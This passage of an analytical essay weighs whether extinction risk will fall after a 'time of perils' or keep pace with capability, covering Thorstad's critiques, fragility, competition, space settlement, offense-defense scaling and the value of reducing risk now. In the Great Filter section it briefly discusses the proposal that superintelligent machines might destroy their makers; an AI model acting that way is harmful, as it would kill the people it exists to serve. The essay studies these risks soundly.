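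Stopping technological development would still leave humanity with nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to make viruses. If those carried a constant extinction risk of even 0.1% a year, humanity would more likely than not be extinct within 700 years. Whether stopping is wise therefore depends on which of Aschenbrenner and Trammell's two kinds of risk humanity faces. Stopping is the safest choice if the danger lies only in making discoveries, but it is fatal in the long run if past discoveries remain dangerous. To end the time of perils, people would have to stop after developing good defences but before developing whatever would have killed them.

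Someone would also have to enforce the halt. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Nora Belrose's fear that the global government needed to ban artificial general intelligence would make permanent tyranny much more likely. The essay also cites a more hopeful precedent, the regulation of nuclear power, which probably slowed American economic growth over 45 years. Other industries kept innovating, though, and the results were hardly catastrophic. This suggests that a country can hold back one technology without stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that every country could hold back a technology that gave a decisive military advantage.

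### Is the hypothesis probably false?

Thorstad (2022) concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". The objections to particular causes are not enough to show this by themselves. If every argument for a claim fails, the claim is as likely as it was before anyone made them, so Thorstad also needs a reason to think the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with.

Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, supplies one by listing what the strongest versions of the hypothesis say:

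- The risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will drop quickly, within a few centuries.
- It will drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

All four have to be true. Thorstad compares the hypothesis to a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. People can invent endless such stories, and most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. Thorstad would give the time of carols less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, and says it is not obvious that we should give the time of perils a 1% chance, or even one chance in 10¹⁵.

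The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied in the comments that the two stories are not remotely equal in credibility. This seems right, because nobody has proposed any cause that would lead to a time of carols. People have proposed at least five that might end a time of perils, and none of these is absurd, though each could fail.

The arithmetic also makes the smallest figures hard to defend. If someone gives each of the four claims a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole hypothesis has a chance of about 1 in 600. To get down to 1 in 10¹⁵, they would have to give each claim a chance of about 1 in 5,600. That would be strange for the first claim, since many specialists think the risk this century is around 10% or not far below, and for the last, which becomes much more likely once we assume that people have found a way to cut the risk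 by a factor of 10,000.

Thorstad's list shows how demanding the strongest versions are, but a bottleneck can be milder. If the risk fell from 10% per century to 0.1% and stayed there, humanity would last another 100,000 years on average. That is less than the million years some people hope for, but much more than the roughly 1,000 years expected at 10%. A person can reasonably think a fall by a factor of 100 is fairly likely without thinking the same of a fall by a factor of 100,000.

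Thorstad has another reason to expect that the danger won't fall. People who think existential risk is high today usually think so because new technologies have given humans more power to destroy. Future technologies will presumably give them far more. Unless greater power stops bringing greater danger, the same reasoning should lead them to expect even greater dangers after the time of perils.

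## The parallel growth hypothesis: danger keeps pace with capability

Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils don't by themselves show that danger will keep growing, because someone could share them and think that the risk is low and will stay low. But for people who think the risk is already high, the main alternative to a bottleneck is the parallel growth hypothesis.

The hypothesis has a rising version and a level version. In the rising version, danger grows faster than protection, so each century is more dangerous than the last. In the level version, the two grow at the same pace, so the hazard rate stays roughly constant. Both versions end in extinction, though the level version takes longer.

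### Danger divided by protection

A simple model treats the hazard rate as a ratio:

hazard rate = danger / protection.

Danger stands for everything that makes extinction more likely, such as the number of lethal technologies and the number of people who can use them. Protection stands for everything that makes it less likely, such as vaccines, treaties and early warning. Neither has a natural unit, so the argument depends on how fast each one grows. The chance of surviving a century is e^(−danger/protection), which stays between 0 and 1 even when the ratio of danger to protection exceeds 1. A ratio of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of survival, and a ratio of 1 gives 37%.

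Suppose that the ratio is 0.1 this century and that danger doubles every century.

| Growth of protection per century | Ratio in the tenth century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| × 2 | 0.1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| × 2.1 | 0.064 | 44% | 12% |
| × 3 | 0.0026 | 74% | 74% |

The top two rows show parallel growth, and the bottom two show bottlenecks. The difference between doubling and growing 2.1 times determines whether humanity has any chance of lasting, but after one century it lowers the ratio only from 0.1 to 0.095, a change too small for anyone to measure. A bottleneck isn't necessarily good news, since in the third row humanity would probably die out before getting through it.

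Even if protection lags behind danger, as people often say, a fixed delay is not enough to make the hazard rate rise. Suppose our defences always match the danger of fifty years earlier. If danger doubles every century, the ratio of danger to protection is 41% higher than it would be without the delay, but it stays level. If danger started doubling every ten years and the delay remained fifty years, the ratio would rise to 32 times what it would be without the delay. A rising hazard rate is therefore most plausible if technology speeds up and institutions don't.

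The 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's economic model used a ratio of this kind to set the hazard. It divided consumption, raised to one power, by the output of the safety sector, raised to another. A critical commentary, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, calls the equation "a vast simplification" but grants that it might turn out to be roughly right. The powers matter as much as the growth rates. If the power on consumption were 2 and the power on safety were 1, doubling both consumption and safety output would double the hazard.

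In Aschenbrenner and Trammell's later model, parallel growth corresponds to the case they exclude by assumption, in which new technology raises the hazard at least as strongly as safety efforts can lower it. Catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilisation. Goff points out in *Scale and Existential Risk* that the condition for survival is stricter if inventing technology is dangerous as well as having it, because safety efforts must then outweigh both effects together. With the numbers from Aschenbrenner and Trammell's simulation, putting all new capacity into safety halves the hazard whenever technology doubles. If inventing technology added a danger that also doubled each time, the same effort would only keep the hazard constant.

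If danger grows with capability, faster progress could shorten humanity's life. In the version of the model where the hazard levels off above zero, a society that stopped at a primitive and fairly safe stage would still die out eventually, but it might last far longer than one that advanced quickly to the more dangerous level.

### Will new inventions keep adding dangers?

The simplest argument for parallel growth extends a trend. In the 2016 essay, Torres observes that humanity could die out in more ways this century than ever before, and expects new dual-use technologies, which people can use for good or harm, to add more. Torres wonders about an "existential risk Singularity", in which the dangers multiply explosively. Many of the scenarios would be ones nobody can describe today, just as nobody in 1900 could have described an engineered virus.

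Torres also points to two trends that reinforce each other. Technologies are becoming more powerful, and some are becoming available to ever smaller groups, so one person might eventually have as much power as a state. If the number of people with access to a weapon doubled and each attempt to use it became twice as likely to succeed, the danger would be four times as great. Protection would have to quadruple to keep the hazard constant.

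Like the argument from past survival, Torres's argument is an extrapolation, though from a record that began in 1945 rather than one of 2,000 centuries. It is stronger in one way, because there is a mechanism: science keeps giving people new powers. But the list of scenarios has grown partly because more people are looking. Supervolcanoes, for example, were dangerous long before anyone listed them. The trend also leaves out protection, and to get from more dangers to a high hazard rate, we need a reason to think protection won't grow at least as fast.

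### Fragility

One possible reason is that progress weakens protection. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is mainly about what a dangerous invention could do. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that harmless inventions could also make civilisation collapse as they accumulate. Technologies build on one another, so each comes to depend on many others, and a failure in one can spread. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

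Manheim uses farming as an example. An efficient farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If something failed, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite navigation, specialised computer chips, an internet connection and remote servers that work out where to water the corn. If a dairy farm's supply software stops working, the farmer may not know what to order and may be unable to feed the cows. The same failure can hit thousands of farms at once, so the neighbours can't help.

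The formula for combining extinction paths also applies to a system that needs all its parts to work. If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a farm with three essential parts has a 3% chance of failing, and a farm with thirty has a 26% chance.

If each of the thirty parts had an independent, equally reliable backup, the complex farm's chance of failing would fall to 0.3%, a tenth of the simple farm's. Complexity is dangerous mainly when people don't install backups, or when a single event can disable both a part and its backup.

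Manheim lists three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any one of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, new technology keeps adding efficiency at the expense of resilience.
- Economic growth never leaves people with so much to spare that they can easily afford resilience.
- Weak points remain hard to find before they fail.

Computer networks are a partial counterexample, because engineers have designed them to survive failures. Manheim replies that engineers plan for the faults they expect and keep only as much spare capacity as those faults require, so an unexpected fault can still break the system. People can often improvise when machines fail, but automation leaves fewer people in a position to do so.

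All three assumptions are plausible for the next few decades, but the hypothesis is true only if they hold for as long as technology advances. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. A collapse would also have to kill everyone to count as extinction. Losing satellites and servers might cause a terrible famine among eight billion people, but survivors could still farm, as humans did for thousands of years without either.

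### Competition

Backups cost money, so a company that does without them can charge less than rivals that pay for them. The lethal reality hypothesis, which dates from 2026, applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. It holds that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, because spending on survival is a competitive disadvantage. A government that pays to prevent a catastrophe two centuries away has less money for its economy and army today, so it loses influence to governments that don't. By the time the danger arrives, the most cautious governments may have the least power to stop it.

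In the public-good problem, countries spend too little on safety but may still spend more as they grow richer. If caution also reduces a country's influence, the problem is worse, because the world as a whole may become less careful over time.

Competition sometimes produces good defences. Animals have immune systems because infections are common and most are survivable, so animals with better defences leave more offspring. Extinction can't select for better defences in this way because it kills everyone, however careful they were. People could still learn to prepare from smaller disasters, but only if those disasters resemble the one that would kill everybody.

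The strength of this pressure depends on how much safety costs. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one takes precautions that lower its growth from 2% a year to 1.9%. After 200 years its economy will be 18% smaller than its rival's, a disadvantage but hardly a fatal one. If the precautions lower its growth to 1.5%, its economy will be 63% smaller. A country that spends a steady 1% of its income on safety, without slowing its growth, never falls further behind.

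Countries have also agreed to share such costs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though each could have tried to leave the work to others. This case was easier than most because substitutes were affordable and scientists could already measure the damage. The lethal reality hypothesis is more convincing for dangers that are expensive to prevent and give no warning, especially if whoever skips the precautions gains a decisive advantage.

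Another part of the hypothesis is that a young civilisation is likely to be close to the least capable kind that could exist, because a species presumably starts building one as soon as it is intelligent enough. Human brains may be close to that minimum, but knowledge and institutions can improve much faster than brains evolve.

### Would settling space make humanity safer?

Space settlement is a good test of the parallel growth hypothesis because it could both protect humanity and endanger it. In 2016 Torres recommended it as perhaps the most practicable way to avoid an existential catastrophe. Torres mentioned its "minimal risks" and concluded that "to survive, we must colonize." Two years later, in the journal *Futures*, Torres argued that settlement would probably lead to disaster.

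Ćirković summarises Torres's new argument in a reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Torres expects settlers to evolve into many species with their own cultures, politics and religions, and those species to fight each other. Torres compares this to what the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called "warre", a condition in which people without a common ruler live in fear of attack even when nobody is fighting.

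Ćirković thinks distance would prevent most of these wars. Attackers would have to cross light years to fight defenders who know their own planetary system and have their supplies at hand. Losing defenders could destroy anything worth stealing, and attackers could get the same resources from billions of undefended stars. He also rejects Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if all their mass were converted into energy, and the process would last tens or hundreds of millions of years.

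How far people spread also matters. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours. Messages to nearby stars take years or decades, which Ćirković compares to the delays in ancient empires. They take millennia only on the scale of the galaxy. He therefore sees no reason to think a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly wars. If technology allows people to change their bodies and minds, they will also diverge on Earth, where their enemies are much easier to reach.

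Ćirković is less convincing about motives. He expects our distant descendants to stop being aggressive once natural selection no longer shapes them. He accepts that goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but says that anyone who expects them to cause wars must prove it. Nobody has evidence about how such beings would behave, so assigning the burden of proof to one side doesn't settle the question.

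Even if Torres is right about the wars, they might not raise the hazard rate. Wars could become far more common as humanity spread, since ten settled worlds make 45 pairs that could fight each other and a hundred make 4,950. But extinction would require every world to fall. Torres's 2018 argument is largely about suffering, and endless war could be terrible without ending humanity. The risk of extinction depends mainly on whether anyone could make a weapon that reaches every world, such as machines that copy themselves and spread from star to star. If so, each new settlement would add people who might launch it and offer much less protection against it.

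Ćirković is right that humanity can't survive on Earth forever, but his own figures suggest it has plenty of time. He cites a traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid impact causing human extinction is about one in 100 million per year. At that rate, humanity has a 99.99% chance of avoiding such an impact for the next 10,000 years, but only a 0.005% chance of avoiding one for the next billion. Natural dangers are therefore a reason to settle space eventually, but not a reason to hurry.

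### How attack and defence scale

Many protections have to work against people trying to defeat them. As technology advances and the world grows richer, attackers and defenders will both have more resources. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side gains more when both increase their spending by the same proportion.

One of their models is about flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can then expect to have

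*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws. The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Later the defender benefits, because fewer flaws remain that it hasn't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

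They find it in land invasions too. In their example, an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, each with room for one unit of troops. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there. With two units on each side, the attacker concentrates on two points while the defender spreads out over all ten, and 1.2 units get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through. France's Maginot Line failed in 1940 because Germany could go around it, and France had left the gap partly to save money.

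This seems to support the bottleneck hypothesis, because protection should eventually win as both sides grow, but only if the number of flaws is limited. If new technology keeps adding flaws, the defender may never catch up. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average. If both sides double their discoveries and there are still ten flaws, the attacker has none. If the number of flaws also doubles, the attacker has five on average.

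A defender against extinction would also have to fix almost every flaw. If a system has ten flaws and each side has found nine, the attacker has a 90% chance of knowing the one the defender missed. The defender can tolerate one usable flaw if it leads to a stolen password, but not if it leads to a virus that kills everyone.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may follow the pattern they describe but that missile defence probably won't. Their reason for optimism therefore doesn't extend to nuclear missiles, the best-established human-made danger.

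Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and hacking partly match the pattern. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers more in the near term, because it can speed up an attack more easily than it can speed up monitoring and repairing large systems. In the longer term, defenders may gain a lasting advantage, since they can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, also warns that the newest AI may favour attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects and concludes that there is no single answer. These forecasts concern computers, which their owners can often repair by installing an update, whereas people have no equally quick remedy for a new disease.

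### The silence of the sky

If dangers usually outgrow protection, they should have done so on other planets too. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, and some habitable planets are billions of years older than the Earth, but astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through its galaxy must be extremely improbable. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity may already have passed it or may still face it.

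Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, explain how most of the filter could lie in the past. Hanson's scheme consists of finding a suitable planet, about nine difficult biological steps, and not destroying oneself. We have passed all but the last. If each of the eleven steps had a 1% chance, the chance for any one star would be one in 10²², and we would expect about one civilisation in the observable universe to pass them all.

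A filter that lies ahead would be consistent with both the bottleneck and parallel growth hypotheses. Most civilisations would die during their dangerous period under the first, while under the second they might survive several crises and die in a later one.

The silence counts against an easy bottleneck if civilisations are common. Suppose 1,000 civilisations had reached our stage in this galaxy. If each had a 73% chance of getting through the bottleneck, as in the earlier example, about 730 would have lasted a very long time, and we might expect to see some of them. To leave a reasonable chance of no survivors, each civilisation's chance of getting through would have to be around one in 1,000 or lower. With a steady risk of 10% per century, the chance that any of the 1,000 had lasted 10,000 years would be only about 3%.

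But nobody knows whether there have been 1,000 civilisations or none, and any survivors may be hard to see. According to Wilman and colleagues, if energy use on Earth kept growing by 2.6% a year, the heat it produced would itself begin to warm the planet by 2250. Civilisations that last may therefore be those that stop growing, and telescopes could easily miss them.

AI is a doubtful explanation for why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Wilman and colleagues discuss Garrett's proposal that superintelligent machines may destroy their makers within 100 to 200 years of the makers becoming a technological civilisation. This could explain why we hear from no biological species. But the machines might survive, and they would be better suited to long space journeys than their makers, so we would still have to explain why nobody has seen them.

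Future searches could help distinguish the two hypotheses. If signs of technology were about as common as signs of life, that would suggest other civilisations had found a way to last, which would support the bottleneck hypothesis. Finding many planets with life but no technology would be more worrying, which is why Bostrom has said he hopes Mars is sterile. Even then, the filter might lie between microbes and people. Life on Earth took about two billion years to produce the complex cells that make up animals and plants, and that step may be the improbable one.

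### How protection could pull ahead

If people ran out of dangerous discoveries to make, their prospects would depend on how much danger the old ones left behind. Suppose the risk from new discoveries is 10% this century, 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and keeps halving. If old discoveries became harmless, humanity would have about an 81% chance of surviving all the new ones. If each left behind a permanent risk a tenth as large, the total risk per century would settle at about 2%, and the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be only 11%.

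A single safeguard can also protect against many different threats. Ćirković mentions refuges, food stockpiles and stores of data and DNA, which could help people survive both natural and human-made disasters. Suppose twenty unrelated technologies each carry a 0.5% risk of extinction per century, for a total of 9.5%. A perfect defence against one of them would lower the total only to 9.1%. A refuge that saved enough people to prevent extinction in half of all such disasters would lower it to 4.9%, and would also offer some protection against technologies nobody has thought of yet. But if twenty more technologies of the same kind appeared, the total would return to 9.5%, so the refuge would have to keep improving.

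Some dangers are general too. A hostile superintelligence could look for the refuge, and a disease that destroyed crops and wild plants might outlast the food in it. General protection is also expensive. Manheim notes that if people could predict how a system would fail, they could replace general resilience with cheaper backups for those failures. Such backups would do little against unforeseen dangers.

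## What each hypothesis implies for the value of reducing risk now

The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends partly on how long humanity would then survive. It might survive a million years if the bottleneck hypothesis is true, and perhaps a few centuries if the parallel growth hypothesis is true. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) calculates how much this difference affects that value, using a simple model that Ord devised and Thomas Adamczewski extended.

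### If the risk never falls

Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and that extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

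Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth *v*, and then a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk gives humanity an extra 10% chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk gives it an extra 1% chance of a future worth 50 centuries, so both are worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

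If the risk of extinction stays high, those who survive this century face the same danger in the next, and will probably succumb within a few more. This weakens the argument, which people often make, that reducing the risk is important because it is high. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a given proportion prevents extinction more often, but each time there is less future to save. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

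This is the version of parallel growth in which risk stays constant. If risk rises, reducing it now is worth even less. For example, if the risk started at 20% and rose by ten percentage points every century, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 0.05*v*, half as much as at a constant 20%.

### If the risk falls after five centuries

In the earlier example, the risk is 20% per century for the first five centuries and 0.01% per century from then on. Once the risk has fallen, the future is worth 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999 centuries. If humanity survives this century, it has a 41% chance of surviving the other four dangerous ones. Its future is then worth about 4,099 centuries, nearly all of them after the bottleneck. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds 0.2*f* to the chance of getting that future, so the cut is worth about 820*fv*. A 10% cut is worth 82 centuries,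 compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls.

For a dangerous period of *N* centuries, Thorstad's general formula is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *V*ₛ,

where *V*ₛ is the value of the future once humanity is safe. The first part is never more than *v*, so a large total has to come from the second. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut this century when the risk during the dangerous period is 20%.

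| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the safety that follows adds almost nothing to the value of reducing risk now, because humanity will almost certainly not survive to reach it. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The person who will be safe after the weekend should do a great deal to survive it, while the person who has to last a whole year would do better to enjoy the days that remain.

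With a short bottleneck, greater risk strengthens the case for reducing it up to a point, although Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk generally weakens that case. Cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth about 18 centuries if the risk were 2% in each of the five dangerous centuries, 82 if it were 20%, and 52 if it were 40%. The value peaks at around 20%, where this century's risk is large but humanity still has a reasonable chance of surviving the other four.

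### Better centuries and lasting protection

The model's least realistic assumption may be that all centuries are equally valuable. Future centuries could have more people, living longer and happier lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of century *n* grow in proportion to *n*, *n*² or *n*³. Cubic growth might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in risk this century, again assuming that risk is constant.

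| Value of century *n* | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| *n* × *v* | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| *n*² × *v* | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| *n*³ × *v* | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk now, but far more when the risk is low. Exponential growth can make the future infinitely valuable even when the risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, growth of only 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, is enough. Thorstad replies that such growth can't go on forever. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, and happiness doesn't rise in proportion to income.

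But growth can matter even if it doesn't go on forever. Suppose every century after this one is worth 1,000 times as much as the present one, and the risk stays at 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth about 80 present-day centuries, nearly as much as under the five-century bottleneck. This is a serious objection to the claim that the case for reducing risk is weak under parallel growth, since the capability that creates the danger might also make life much better. That improvement would have to come soon, though, because at that level of risk humanity has only a one in three chance of lasting five centuries.

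Another way to raise the value is to reduce the risk in later centuries too. If a measure cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, it is worth

*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*.

At a 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth five ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Removing all risk for the next *N* centuries and then letting it return is worth *N* centuries, because it only postpones the danger. A pause in science can work the same way. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a one-year pause before the time of perils delays that period by a year, but humanity still has to survive it.

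### Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true

Even a small chance of a bottleneck can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the five-century bottleneck and a 99% chance to a constant 20% risk. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 82*v* + 0.99 × 0.1*v*, or about 0.92*v*. That is about nine times what it would be worth if they ruled out a bottleneck. If they gave the bottleneck only a 1 in 820 chance, it would still account for about half of the expected value.

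Yetter-Chappell uses this reasoning against Thorstad, and the arithmetic is right. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, but the expected value is small only if the hypothesis is extremely improbable. Thorstad has since argued that the strongest versions of the hypothesis may be that improbable, though this is hard to defend for milder versions.

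In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, Thorstad also warns against repeating the move. Someone who relies on three separate claims, each with a 1% chance, is left with one chance in a million, so the stakes have to be a million times larger to compensate. Some philosophers think people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, but they disagree about how small. The Marquis de Condorcet would have ignored probabilities around one in 100,000, while Bradley Monton sets the limit at about one in two quadrillion. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If a large payoff also depends on a bottleneck with a 1% chance, the combined probability is one in ten million, which is below Condorcet's limit but well above Monton's.

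Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk doesn't have the same effect. The cut is worth *fv* at every level, so it is also worth *fv* on average. Averaging the risk and the value of the future separately gives the wrong answer. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century forever. The average risk is about 10%, and the average future is worth about 5,000 centuries, so multiplying the averages would value a 10% cut at 50 centuries. Its real value is a tenth of a century, 500 times less, because the future is likely to be long only if the risk is already low, in which case a 10% cut removes very little risk.

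### Other errors in such calculations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds a similar fault in an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that ten billion people could live on Earth for a million years if no such catastrophe occurred. If the biological risk is 2% per century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved. But it leaves out all the other ways humanity could go extinct in those million years. Thorstad's corrections raise the cost greatly.

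| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| No other risks | $0.125 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in every century | $50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century, biological risk cut in this century only | $250 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life. But the corrected figures assume that the total risk stays at 20%. With the five-century bottleneck, cutting only this century's biological risk would cost about 50 cents per year of life. The disagreement about whether the money is well spent is therefore largely about how the hazard rate changes over time.

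Thorstad also criticises a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live in that period. Bostrom infers that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The inference works only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, and people today can't control most of that risk. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. A small cut in this century's risk could achieve what Bostrom describes only if humanity were already likely to be extremely safe in later centuries.

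The third mistake is to assume that the future population will be as large as the Earth or the galaxy could support. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's estimate for a future on Earth is 50 million billion. If the lower projection is right, few people would live in the long safe period after a bottleneck, and the two hypotheses would differ much less about the value of reducing risk now. But the projection extends present trends in family life for centuries. Thorstad accepts that it could be wrong, and even a modest chance of a later recovery would greatly raise the expected population.

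### Improving the future as well as preserving it

The value of the future depends on how good a surviving civilisation is, as well as on whether civilisation survives. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that a surviving civilisation will on average achieve 10% of the value it could. Removing the 20% risk would then gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

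The comparison between reducing risk now and improving the future doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assumes that people today cannot affect the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance multiplies the gains from both equally and cancels out. But an improvement has to last as long as the civilisation to achieve its full value, which could mean thousands of centuries with a bottleneck and only a few with parallel growth. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making such improvements the strongest argument against prioritising them.

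Forethought adds that the worlds people save may be worse than average, because a badly run world is more likely to need saving. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and achieves 19% of its possible value if it survives. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the value is 1%. When people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they save has an expected 1.9% of its possible value, compared with an average of 10% across the two cases.

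Reducing extinction risk can make the future less valuable. In an example from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable forever. Creating it would be a mistake, because losing 5% of the future's value is worse than a 1% chance of losing all of it.

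That verdict assumes that the danger ends with the century. Suppose instead that bioterrorism carried a 1% risk in every century and all other dangers together carried 0.1%. The future would be worth about 90 centuries without the world government and about 950 with it, even after the 5% loss. Under parallel growth, people might therefore have reason to accept permanent restrictions that would lose far more value than they saved in a bottleneck, if the restrictions worked.

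### Practical priorities

If humanity is in a bottleneck, temporary measures can do lasting good. A treaty that restrained dangerous research for 200 years and then collapsed would still have worked if the danger had passed by then. Shortening the dangerous period is especially valuable. In the example with five centuries at 20% risk, ending the period one century early would be worth about 820 centuries, as much as removing all of this century's risk. Permanently cutting the later risk of 0.01% per century by a tenth would be worth about 364 centuries, over four times as much as a 10% cut this century, but people today have little idea how to do that.

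Under parallel growth, protection has to keep improving. In the earlier example, where danger and protection both double every century, one extra doubling of protection would raise the chance of surviving 100 centuries from 0.005% to about 0.7%, if later generations preserved it. Making protection grow by a factor of 2.1 each century, instead of 2, would raise the chance to 12%. The hypothesis therefore favours research and institutions that help later generations respond to new dangers over a defence against one particular weapon. It also favours slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, if people can keep it slow.

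Later generations may not cooperate in keeping risk low. Thorstad gives the example of a generation that runs a 10% risk when the aim is an average of one in a million. About 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average back down to that level. Each would have to make sacrifices for safety that mostly benefits its successors, and no generation can punish later ones for being careless. The bottleneck hypothesis doesn't remove this problem, since risk must stay low after the bottleneck, but keeping it low would be easier if the worst dangers were permanently gone.

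The danger of extinction may also discourage people from working to reduce it. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a higher risk makes people value the future less, so they invest less in prevention. Parents who expect to die can still provide for their descendants, but extinction would leave none. The paper recommends binding international agreements to make societies act with more foresight than their members would choose.

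People now alive have a reason to reduce the risk on either hypothesis. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction in their lifetimes from 20% to 18% would save 160 million of them in expectation, however long humanity lasted afterwards. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. Forethought uses this figure to calculate that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.
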